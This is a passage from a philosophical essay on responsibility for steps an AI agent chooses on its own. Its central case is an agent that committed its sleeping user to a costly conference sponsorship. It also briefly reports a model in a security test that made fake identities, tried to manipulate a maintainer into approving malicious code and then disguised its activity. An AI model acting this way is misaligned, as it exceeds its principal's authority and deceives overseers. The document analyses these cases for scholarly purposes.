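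Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, if only indirectly, and accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps where people have lost control. An agent left running overnight may fall within that limit, depending on how loosely we interpret "supervised". Engineers who improve a product after complaints count as supervisors in his sense, but that kind of supervision could not have stopped the sponsorship.

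### What acting together requires

A supervisor is not enough to make an activity joint, and philosophers of action have tried to say what else is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* begins with an example from John Searle. People scattered about a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. On another day, dancers make the same movements there as part of a performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend.

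Bratman builds such shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a lecture published in 2022, uses the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together. The account has five parts:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together. To avoid circularity, "together" has a neutral sense here, in which two strangers on the same plane also travel together.
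2. Each intends that this happen partly by way of the other's intention. Someone who plans to take the other person to Boston in the trunk of a car doesn't meet this condition.
3. Each intends that they get there through subplans that mesh, and by responding to one another along the way.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, or they have exchanged promises.
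5. All of this is more or less out in the open, so that each can know it about the other. In earlier versions this was a requirement of common knowledge, where each also knows that the other knows, and so on.

Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) gives an example of two cooks whose subplans don't mesh. One plans to deglaze a pan with water, and the other secretly replaces the water with wine. They still cook dinner, but not in the way the first cook planned. Participants' subplans needn't mesh from the start, as long as both participants are committed to resolving any conflict. They must also respond to each other as they act. Two singers who listen to each other are singing a duet jointly. If they each come in at a fixed time by their watches, they planned the duet together, but the singing itself is what Bratman calls "prepackaged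 cooperation".

Two features of Bratman's account matter for machines. First, the intentions can be tacit, so a partner needn't be thinking about them if they are disposed to keep track of the other's part and support it. Second, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a pair that fails one of them may still be acting together in some other way.

### Booking the cheapest flight

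Yao gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week". The agent searches several airlines, compares prices, enters the payment details and completes the booking. In Yao's view, such systems produce a "functional illusion" of shared activity because they mimic mutual responsiveness, interlocking subplans and persistence, but have no shared intention and no common knowledge. Checking the conditions for shared activity one at a time gives a slightly more mixed result, and the person fails some of them too.

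Normally neither the user nor the system intends that the two of them book the flight together. The user intends to have a ticket. The system may have something that works like an intention that a flight be booked, since it keeps trying other sites when one fails. But this doesn't include an intention to act with the user. A system can easily imitate that missing intention by writing "let's find you a flight."

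The interlocking goes only one way. The system works on the booking because the user asked it to, and a well-built one stops when she cancels. She relies on the system, but she doesn't care whether anything like an intention on its part produces the ticket. If the company replaced the system with a fixed script that found the same fare, she would still get everything she intended.

A system can imitate the way partners mesh their subplans, and do it well or badly. Suppose the cheapest flight lands at midnight and the user has promised to have dinner with a colleague that evening. A system that can see her calendar may notice the conflict and suggest an earlier flight, as a good partner would. Without the calendar, any mesh is luck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accidental mesh doesn't show a cooperative attitude. Because the user left the means open, she also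 has hardly any subplans about the booking, so the system's subplans have to mesh with the rest of her life, which she may never have mentioned.

Persistence is one-sided as well. The agent keeps working as long as the instruction stands, and it keeps track of the task over many turns, which Yao counts as imitated persistence. But the user's intention doesn't depend on the agent's, since she will book the flight herself if it fails.

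Only the goal is open to both the user and the system. Yao denies that current systems can have genuine common knowledge, but Bratman's more recent wording requires less than that, and the instruction is at least available to both parties. The steps are not open in this way, since the user does not know which flight the system has picked until the confirmation arrives.

The remaining condition is mutual responsiveness. In a long chat, the system adjusts to the user's corrections and she adjusts to what it finds. This comes close to meeting the condition and may even meet it. Once the system is working alone, she is doing nothing it could respond to and has no part to perform, whereas the singers with their watches each had one.

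The conditions come closest to being met when the user and the system plan in conversation. For example, they compare fares, the user rejects a midnight arrival, and they settle on a morning flight. But she has then accepted the flight before the system books it, so it is a means she intended, and we don't need a theory of joint action to explain why she is its author. People argue about authorship when the goal-setter was absent, as Heyneman was, and in those cases there is very little shared planning. Yao warns that users treat the imitation as real, trust the system more and check it less.

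### Captains, crews and hired painters

Perhaps Bratman's conditions are the wrong test, because a user and an AI system aren't equals. Bratman developed them for activities in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as singing duets or painting a house with a friend. Shapiro extends them to groups with a chain of command.

In his example, some friends are sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier trip they coordinated badly in storms and wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so this time they appoint a captain. They are still sailing together. The captain, like everyone else, needs all their subplans to mesh, but only she can give orders, and the crew must revise their plans to fit them.

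Shapiro uses this to define authority within an activity. A captain has authority over a sailor if she intends that he adopt her orders as subplans and revise his other subplans to fit them, he intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge between them. A sailor who ignores an order is irrational, because he is acting against his own intention to defer. He isn't necessarily doing wrong, since a gang of bank robbers can also have a leader with this authority. Shapiro drops the requirement of mutual responsiveness in action, because sailors may take their cues from the captain and not from one another.

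This suits AI agents much better. A user intends that the system adopt the instruction as its plan, and developers train systems to do roughly that. However, Shapiro adds authority to an activity that is already shared, so anyone applying the extension to Heyneman must still show that he and the program had a shared intention.

Shapiro argues that people can act together without intending the joint activity. Abel pays Baker $1,000 to scrape the old paint off his house and pays Charlie the same to put on a new coat. Neither man cares about the house. When Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting, Baker says it doesn't matter to him, because he will get his money anyway. If Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they will have painted the house together, though neither intended that they paint it. On Shapiro's account, they are connected by a shared plan. Someone designed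 the plan so that the group could do the job, and each member accepts it, which includes letting the others do their parts. They must also carry out their own parts intentionally and settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this must be common knowledge.

This account doesn't require an AI agent to care about Davos, just as it doesn't require Baker to care about the house, which removes one obstacle to saying that the person and the system act together. But of the people in the painters' story, Heyneman most resembles Abel, who wanted the result and gave out the work but did none of the painting. If Heyneman had used several agents, they might have resembled Baker and Charlie.

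According to Shapiro, when a shared plan doesn't cover something, the participants may have to devise their own subplans, and these are not shared unless the others come to accept them. One painter can agree that the other will do the scraping without agreeing to let him use the ladder for the next hour. So even if Heyneman and the agent shared a plan to get him to Davos, the sponsorship was not part of it. The agent chose it on its own, and Heyneman rejected it when he found out. Showing that the two were engaged in a joint activity is therefore not enough to show that he was a joint author of every step.

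### The passenger and the car

Köhler rejects the step from supervised agency to acting together. A passenger who supervises a car on autopilot may intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends to drive to a certain address. Neither intends that the two of them drive home, yet the car does everything that anyone wants from it. Nyholm's own example therefore shows that supervised agency can occur without joint action. Shapiro's captain doesn't help, because that account still requires a shared intention. Köhler thinks the shared plan doesn't help either, since we can equally well imagine that the passenger and the car never accept one.

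Other theories of joint action exclude machines altogether. According to Margaret Gilbert, people who do something together owe it to one another to play their parts. If Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and he goes so fast that she can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert insists that this obligation isn't a moral one. But Köhler argues that it is similar enough to a moral obligation that only a being with the capacities of a moral agent could have it, which rules out minimal agents.

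Searle holds that when people act together, each must have a "we-intention", a basic biological phenomenon that we can't analyse into simpler intentions. On this view, a computer could not have one even in principle. Köhler adds that even if we dropped the biological requirement, we would still have no informative test for whether a system had such an intention. Searle's theory does explain why working with an AI system can feel like teamwork. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that someone can have a we-intention when nobody else is taking part. For example, I might think that we are pushing your stalled car when you are only leaning on it to stretch your calves. A user who thinks "we are booking a flight" could be making the same mistake.

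Köhler is right that supervision doesn't make an activity joint, and a case without machines shows this. In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby mention a cook who helps make hollandaise sauce only because a crazed chef is holding a gun. The cook pursues a goal set by the chef, who watches and can step in at any moment. That fits Nyholm's description of collaboration, but it would be strange to say that the two are collaborating.

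The objection doesn't show that people and machines never act together, though. Köhler presents Bratman's conditions as both necessary and sufficient, which is more than Bratman claims in the 2022 lecture. Köhler also grants that an AI system might one day meet them, but argues that most systems don't need to meet them because they only have to provide a service. That is plausible for a car but less clear for an agent that drafts a plan, asks what the user thinks and revises it.

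Zhang and Varshney give a different reason for doubt in *Conceptualizing Agency*, and it would apply to that agent too. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. In a joint activity, this knowledge can be spread across the participants. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan, but he can refer the question "why?" to the captain, who does. In their view, a user can't do the same with an AI system and can only say what it did, because the system isn't conscious and so there is no real "other" to give reasons.

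They assert that AI systems lack consciousness but offer little argument for it, though much of their view depends on it. The weaker claim that a language model's explanation of its own output may be a plausible story made up afterwards would support their view nearly as well, because it makes sense to refer a question to a partner only if the answer is likely to be the real reason for the step. If Heyneman asked his agent why it had accepted the offer, he would have had to check the answer against the messages.

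### Less demanding kinds of joint action

Strasser and Wilby think the usual standards are too high even for some humans. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single intention without a large network of beliefs. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, you have to know that coffee is a liquid and what pouring is. Yet infants and young children, who don't have the whole network, clearly do things with other people. Strasser and Wilby conclude that agency comes in degrees, and see no reason it should require biology. They propose a minimal, asymmetric kind of joint action, in which the human and the machine have to meet different conditions.

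They admit that both partners in a truly collaborative activity intend the end, and that it isn't clear any machine does, because a designer or user always provides its ends. They respond by adopting what they call the AI-stance towards a machine partner, which means treating it as fully rational about means but unable to compare, evaluate or reconsider ends. In human partnerships, the person who knows most about the ends tends to know most about the means as well. But a human can sometimes defer completely to a machine about means even though it can't help decide the ends.

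This describes the Davos agent well. It found a way for Heyneman to attend the conference and, as far as we know, never checked whether attending was worth 24,000 francs. But the case also shows the problem with deferring to the system completely about means. Whether a sponsorship is a good means depends on what other ends Heyneman needed the money for. A system that makes no judgments about ends can't be an expert on means that use up resources the person needs elsewhere. A person can safely defer to it about the order in which to search the airlines' websites, but not about how much to spend.

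Strasser and Wilby also supported the claim about ends by predicting that artificial general intelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, but AI has advanced so much since then that this is now weak support. A current language model will give a reasoned answer when asked whether a goal is sensible. In ordinary use, however, someone else still sets the goal.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, place some exchanges with language models between tool use and proper social interaction, and consider whether future models might be "junior participants in asymmetric joint actions". *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a human and a machine can form a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness, provided that their goals align, their functions complement each other and their interaction is stable. If so, the pair itself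 might be the author of a decision, though a single errand on one night hardly meets the stability condition.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, grade human-machine interaction by whether the human and the machine share a goal and whether people anticipated everything the machine might do. In *coordination*, each pursues its own goal and takes account of the other. In *collaboration*, they share a goal that the human defined, and people have anticipated and programmed everything the machine can do. In *cooperation*, they also share a goal that the human defined, but nobody has anticipated everything the machine can do. *Social partnership* is the kind of relationship two people can have, in which the partners are roughly equal.

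Heyneman and his agent would count as cooperating, which Schmidt and Loidolt accept as a weak form of partnership. The strong form would require an agent that one could treat as an end in itself and not merely as a tool. The user's feeling of having a partner isn't enough. Schmidt and Loidolt also suggest why robotics researchers nearly always choose Bratman's theory over its rivals: engineers can model the contents of intentions as information, whereas the other theories seem to require conscious experience. But in their view, the model leaves out much of what matters when humans act together.

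The scheme makes part of the dispute between Nyholm and Köhler look like a disagreement about words. In this scheme, a machine "shares" a goal if it pursues the goal a human gave it. Köhler can accept that the car does this and still deny that the car and the passenger have a shared intention. This leaves open whether sharing a goal in this weak sense affects who is responsible.

### Why joint action does not divide the blame

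When two adults rob a bank, both are to blame, and having a partner doesn't halve either one's guilt. If one partner can't bear blame, there is even less reason to divide it. Nyholm makes this point with his example, in which the child does most of the work but the adult is responsible. His account therefore can't be used to shift some of the blame to the machine.

Strasser and Wilby are more willing to divide responsibility between the person and the machine. They suggest that people who can't predict what a machine will do, or react quickly enough to stop it, might deserve a smaller share. That may well be true, but the same lack of foresight and control would excuse someone using an unpredictable tool, so joint action isn't the reason. Reducing the person's share also doesn't mean that the machine must bear the rest. Strasser and Wilby also raise the possibility of equipping machines with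 liability insurance, but this would only ensure that victims receive money, not make the machine blameworthy.

Acting together might still affect how much the human is to blame. Nyholm asks who supervises the machine, who can stop it and who understands it. Köhler points out that we would ask the same questions about a harmful instrument, so we can reach the same answers with the instrument account, without any theory of joint action.

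The bank robbery is a special case, although it seems to show more than this. The adult chose a criminal end and got a child to pursue it with a gun, which is bad however we describe their relationship. Heyneman's end was innocent, and the trouble came from the means. A closer comparison would be if the child who was told to rake the leaves swapped the family's ladder for a neighbour's leaf blower. The parent would have to go next door and sort it out, and would also be to blame if they should have expected something like this and kept a closer watch. It makes no difference whether the parent and child were gardening together.

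The two accounts could give different answers when the goal-setter has taken every reasonable care. On the instrument account, harm that results despite such care can be an accident. But partners in a joint venture sometimes have to answer for what one of them does in carrying out the common plan, even if the others were careful. So if Heyneman had set a clear limit and the agent had ignored it, the organisers might still say that Heyneman and the agent had made the commitment together. However, a step that breaks the limit isn't part of the common plan, for the reason Shapiro's painters illustrate. And a partner who has to answer for a step may still not deserve any blame for it.

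Nyholm's account is more useful for understanding the role of the other people involved. The car in his example pursues its owner's goals in a way that its maker determines, and the Davos agent likewise worked for Heyneman in a way he hadn't designed. If there is any responsibility to divide in the Davos case, it is between Heyneman and the people who decided how the agent would negotiate and when it would ask him.

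## The view that the system itself is the author

On Heyneman's side of the Davos negotiation, only the program considered the sponsorship before accepting it. Heyneman was asleep, and the product's designers had presumably never heard of the businessman. If whoever did the reasoning behind a decision is its author, the program seems to be the only candidate.

The system can be the author of a subgoal on this view even if it didn't set its own end goal. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that humans still specify most of the end goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. On this view, the system is the author of only that part. The view is also consistent with the main objections to the other two views, which are that Heyneman didn't intend the sponsorship, and that he and the agent didn't choose it together because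 the agent chose it alone.

Defenders of this view have the difficult task of showing that the process inside the system was practical reasoning, or close to it, because a process can settle a question without reasoning about it. A coin toss can settle where two people have dinner, but nobody thinks the coin decided. Researchers worked out long ago what a machine would need in order to plan as Bratman says people do, which helps the defenders' case.

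### An artificial planner

The 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues is a belief-desire-intention architecture, which means that it represents an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. It is a specification and not a working program. It has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, the plans the agent has adopted, and a library of recipes, which are plans the agent knows about but hasn't adopted. Their example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment and has adopted a plan to fix a faulty display. From there the components work together as follows:

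1. The plan has a gap, so the means-end reasoner proposes replacing the picture tube. Rosie adopts this as an intention and sets off with a new tube.
2. On arrival, Rosie discovers that the contrast is turned off. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up.
3. This option conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, so it fails the filter. But it is so much cheaper that it triggers the override, and the plan comes up for reconsideration.
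4. Deliberation weighs the two options in light of Rosie's beliefs and desires. Rosie drops the old intention and forms a new one, which joins the adopted plans and restricts the next round.

In another version, the old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie reconsiders and finds that a repair would be slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent weighing the options.

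No override can avoid every mistake of this kind. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an override must use fewer resources than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It must also be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would conclude, since a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary.

The 1988 paper left the override's conditions open. Martha Pollack, one of its authors, and Marc Ringuette later filled them in for a simulated agent in Tileworld, a grid on which the agent pushes tiles into holes to score points while new holes keep appearing. In one version, the agent deliberates by estimating the value of each hole *h* that needs *n* tiles:

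LV(*h*) = score(*h*) / (distance from agent to *h* + the sum, over the *n* tiles, of 2 × distance from *h* to the tile)

Suppose a hole is worth 12 points and is four steps away, and the two tiles it needs are one and three steps from the hole. Its value is then 12 / (4 + 2 + 6) = 1. The override is simpler and compares only the scores. The agent reconsiders its current hole if a new one is worth over *v* points more, where *v* is set by the researchers. If *v* is 5, an agent heading for a 10-point hole ignores one worth 14 but reconsiders if one worth 16 appears. Even then, it may keep heading for the 10-point hole, because the override only makes it reconsider.

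In a planner like this, we can identify the step at which the machine chose one hole over another. The researchers set *v*, which determined how readily the agent would change its plan, but they didn't choose the hole. They are a little like parents who raise a cautious child, although parents can't set a child's caution precisely.

### How far language-model agents resemble it

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps the belief-desire-intention model onto agents built on generative models. Memory and a record of the state of the world serve as beliefs, while structured plans and queued tool calls serve as intentions. The generative model can draft a plan, but the surrounding software has to adopt, monitor and revise it. Commitment means that the software carries out the adopted plan through checked steps unless something such as new evidence or too much risk triggers a review.

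An agent with software of that kind resembles the 1988 design fairly closely. In a bare loop, the plan may be only a passage in the text that the model reads before writing again. Nobody has published which kind Heyneman's agent was, or whether it compared the sponsorship with any alternative, such as declining politely and trying someone else.

In one respect, a language-model agent has a better claim to authorship than the older planners. Those planners chose among recipes in a library, so whoever wrote the recipe had some share in the choice. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that language models can generate plans as they go, without relying on a preprogrammed library. Presumably nobody at Tasklet wrote a recipe for buying a sponsorship when no one offers a free slot.

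There is some evidence that models represent a coming step before they take it, so such a plan may be more than text that reads like planning. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal state that encodes a subgoal while a model is writing code. When the researchers inserted such an encoding into a separate run with a different user request, it could reveal the model's future actions in many situations. But an intention in Bratman's sense must also resist reconsideration and rule out other options, and a state can encode the next step without doing either.

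### The functionalist argument

Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or an intention is the role it plays, and that the material doesn't matter. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to machines, using an account of agency that he developed with Philip Pettit for firms, courts and states. An intentional agent meets three conditions:

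- It has representational states, which encode how things are.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be.
- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

The Davos agent seems to meet all three. It registered that a businessman was willing to talk and what he was asking for, it aimed to get Heyneman a place, and it used what it had registered to send messages that served this aim.

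List's reason for taking such descriptions literally comes from the social sciences. Economists can't make sense of what firms do without treating them as agents with goals. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Similarly, we couldn't learn from a complete record of the model's arithmetic why the agent moved from asking for coffee to buying a sponsorship, but we can explain it in a sentence by citing the agent's goal. Unlike Daniel Dennett, for whom a system is an agent if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour, List takes successful prediction only as evidence of agency.

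List concludes that sufficiently autonomous systems are new loci of agency, distinct from their designers and users. Parents do a lot to shape their children, but normally they aren't responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison supports the claim that the system made the choice, but it is less helpful for deciding who should answer for it. An adult child has a life of their own, while the agent was running an errand for Heyneman. List allows that people can be responsible for a system's actions if they operated it, authorised its use or designed it.

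The three conditions are easy to meet, which weakens the argument. Chai and Railton are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, characterize AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their account doesn't require human-like mental states.

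If agency comes in degrees, authorship, in the sense of settling a matter, plausibly does too. A vacuum cleaner that turns left at a chair leg settles very little. An agent settles a good deal more if, after its request for coffee fails, it works out that a sponsorship might achieve the same goal. A person who did the same would count as having made a decision.

### Does a language model commit itself to anything?

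Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be authors in the sense that responsibility requires:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and so can answer for its actions, endorse them or repudiate them.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
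4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Intentionality here means being about something. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person who sees a dog has a thought that means something to that person, so its intentionality is intrinsic. Keshet holds that a language model's intentionality is derived, like the thermometer's. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can lead to different outputs, but this variation comes from randomness, not choice. Keshet says the same of models that reason step by step, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an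 external score, and not by recognising reasons as reasons.

The point about sampling is correct but unnecessary to the argument. Developers can switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen anything. The interesting question about randomness is how much the outcome depended on it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) says that a mental state controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without that state and, with it, would also have acted in other similar circumstances. If someone reran the Davos conversation a hundred times with small changes of wording and the agent accepted the sponsorship in ninety-five runs, its goal and its reading of the situation would explain the acceptance. If it accepted in only three, the acceptance would look more like a slip than a decision.

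The fourth premise therefore has to rest on intrinsic intentionality, and Keshet's reply to functionalism on this point is inadequate. Keshet argues that functional equivalence in inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists care about the causal roles of internal states, which can differ greatly between two systems with the same inputs and outputs. Keshet also describes models as trained only to predict human text, without learning from their own output. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers now go on to train models on their own attempts at tasks, rewarding those that succeed. This further training doesn't give a model a point of view, but it means that "statistical regularities in language use" is an incomplete account of what shapes the model's behaviour.

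An agent that keeps a plan for days is a harder case than Keshet's examples, which are single answers and chains of reasoning. On Monday, for example, an agent might write in a file that it will look for a speaking slot and won't agree to any payment. On Wednesday it receives an offer that involves payment, reads the file and declines. The plan ruled out an option before the agent weighed it, as an intention does in Bratman's theory. By the standard of *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), keeping the plan also makes the system more of an agent, because its commitments persist, guide its choice among alternatives and change with feedback. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a similar design for conversation, which stores messages to send later, along with occasions to reconsider them when something new happens.

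So if "commitment" means what it means in the planning theory, Keshet's conclusion doesn't hold for every system built on a language model. It may still hold in Keshet's own sense. Suppose someone edits the file on Tuesday night so that it permits payments of up to 30,000 francs. On Wednesday the agent will probably follow the new plan as readily as it would have the old one. A person who found such an entry in her diary might well say she would never have written it, because her commitment is connected to her memories and values, and the diary only reminds her of it. An agent with enough stored history might notice that the entry didn't fit, and developers could build one to check. The objection is therefore strong against most current agents, but it concerns how developers build them rather than what any language model could do.

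*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies that rely on abilities the agent lacks in its deployment, as when a chatbot that can't send reminders promises one for tomorrow. It also mentions an older distinction in agent research between what an agent can commit itself to and what it can commit others to. The Davos agent had no money, so its "yes" could commit only Heyneman, if anyone.

### Selecting, intending and deserving blame

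The claims "the system chose it", "the system meant to do it" and "the system is to blame" need different evidence, but people often infer each from the one before.

A system *selected* a step if its own processing picked that step from others it could have taken. The Davos agent could have declined, and as far as anyone knows, its own processing led it to accept, so it almost certainly selected that step.

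To show that the system *intended* the step, we need evidence that the step was part of a plan. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes this approach to artificial agents, drawing on Bratman's theory but leaving states of mind out of its model. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a case with good evidence. During a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The cover-up makes sense as a way of protecting a plan already under way. For the Davos agent, the shift from coffee to sponsorship suggests that it accepted the sponsorship as a means. It doesn't follow that the agent intended to leave Heyneman with a bill he couldn't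 pay, since it may have had no information about his finances.

A plan is not enough to show that the system is *blameworthy*. Besides the familiar conditions of knowledge and control, List requires that an entity be able to make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them. The Davos agent may have failed the knowledge condition for the same reason that its filter failed, although it could have asked. Whether it could make normative judgements is more disputed. Current models produce competent moral arguments, but Keshet objects that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. People do this too, but they are usually embarrassed when someone points it out.

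List argues that a system has free will, in a practically useful sense, if it is an intentional agent with alternatives and control over its actions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports a study in which the philosopher Frank Martela concludes that two agents built on language models qualify. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* calls List's conditions necessary but insufficient. It grants that they may establish functional autonomy, but holds that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which in turn requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment. Moral responsibility is a higher level still. The Davos agent apparently never questioned whether Davos was worth the money, so it would remain at the lowest level, functional autonomy.

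The view that the system is the author is thus well supported if it means that the system selected the step, and fairly well supported for some systems if it means that the system intended it. Neither claim makes the system blameworthy (the view that no one is responsible assumes that machines can't be blamed). The claims also don't clear the people involved, since Heyneman can still be responsible for letting the agent choose.

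### Legal persons without blame

Lawmakers could hold an AI system responsible without first settling whether it is a moral agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A society could then make an AI system subject to sanctions and able to enter into contracts without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

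Leibo and colleagues take a rule of maritime law as their model. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind several shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and settle the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be no human left to sue, but a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

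Fourie reaches a similar position by distinguishing moral agency from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Companies already have legal agency, and an AI system might be given it without anyone supposing that the system has a conscience.

One objection is that owners and developers would use such a person to avoid liability. They could set up an agent with no assets, let it take the risks, and send anyone with a complaint to the agent. List warns against letting people escape liability because "the algorithm did it", and suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance could back that responsibility. Where a system can't be a responsible agent, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay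 for the harm even if they did nothing wrong.

Fourie answers that legal agency for AI should add to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers, not replace it. That meets the objection in principle, but a claim against an agent is worth only as much as the money set aside to meet it. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it, whereas an owner who loses one copy of a program can start another. If the law had required Heyneman's agent to carry a deposit of 30,000 francs, the organisers could have claimed the fee from the deposit, provided that the agent had authority to make the deal. Without a deposit, suing the agent would have got them nothing, and a rule that made them sue it first would only have delayed their claim against Heyneman or the company.

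## The view that no one is responsible

Suppose Heyneman had told his agent not to spend anything, the engineers at Tasklet had tested the product carefully, and the agent had bought the sponsorship anyway. Heyneman and the engineers would both have good excuses, and most philosophers doubt that an AI system can bear blame. The organisers would have a fair complaint but nobody to bring it against. People who believe in responsibility gaps have this kind of case in mind.

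### Two arguments for a gap

Traditionally, whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this stops being fair once machines learn, because a learning machine can change the rules it follows while it is running. One example is a lift system that learns to keep waiting times short. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that it will eventually settle on some optimal behaviour, but can't predict what a lift will do in a given situation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

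1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which they lack if they can't predict its behaviour.
2. Once a learning machine is running, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
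5. So no one is responsible.

Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines or accept the gap, and he thinks giving them up isn't realistic. An agent like Heyneman's doesn't usually retrain itself during a task. But its actions depend on text nobody has seen in advance, such as the businessman's replies, so the point about prediction still applies.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws the opposite practical conclusion from a case in war. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead, and rules out the candidates in turn:

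1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
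4. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it.
5. The machine is not responsible, because only something that we could punish can be responsible, and we can't punish a machine that doesn't suffer.
6. So no one is responsible for the deaths, and it is unethical to use such weapons.

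The premise about the officer needs the most defence. When an artillery shell lands off target, we hold the officer who ordered the firing responsible for accepting that risk. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are different because they are designed to choose their own targets, though they may hit them more reliably than a shell would. Child soldiers are a closer comparison. A child assassin may be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the adult who gives the order doesn't control the child, and the child is too young to bear the blame.

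This comparison may hurt the argument more than it helps. Most people would blame an officer who sent a child to kill, and would blame the officer more for using a child, just as they blame the adult in Nyholm's bank robbery. Sparrow admits in a footnote that people can share responsibility for an outcome by creating the circumstances in which someone else acted. Several replies build on that admission.

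### The argument applied to subgoals

The argument is easier to sympathise with when nobody set out to hurt anyone. For a harmful step that an AI system chose for itself, it goes like this:

1. The goal was innocent, and the goal-setter did nothing wrong in handing it over.
2. No person controlled whether the system would take the harmful step.
3. No person foresaw the step, or should have foreseen it.
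4. People are responsible for a step only if they controlled it and foresaw it, or should have.
5. The system can't be responsible.
6. So no one is responsible for the step.

Much of this fits the Davos case. There is nothing wrong with wanting to speak at a conference, Heyneman was asleep when the agent said yes, and nobody could have predicted that particular deal. But the opening premise covers both the goal and the act of handing it over, and people can hand over an innocent goal carelessly.

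### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. She makes no effort to find out what might go wrong before she sends it out, and afterward she can't control it or predict with any precision what it will do. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, although she didn't foresee the accident.

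Königs concludes that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and asks those who believe in such gaps to say when that happens. They would have to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system does the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did it.

According to this reply, the goal-setter did something wrong, or someone should have foreseen the step. It relies on the idea that foreseeing a kind of harm can be enough for responsibility, which raises the problem of how broad the kind may be. "Something will go wrong" covers every possible harm, and if foreseeing that much were enough, everyone who used a computer would be responsible for whatever it did.

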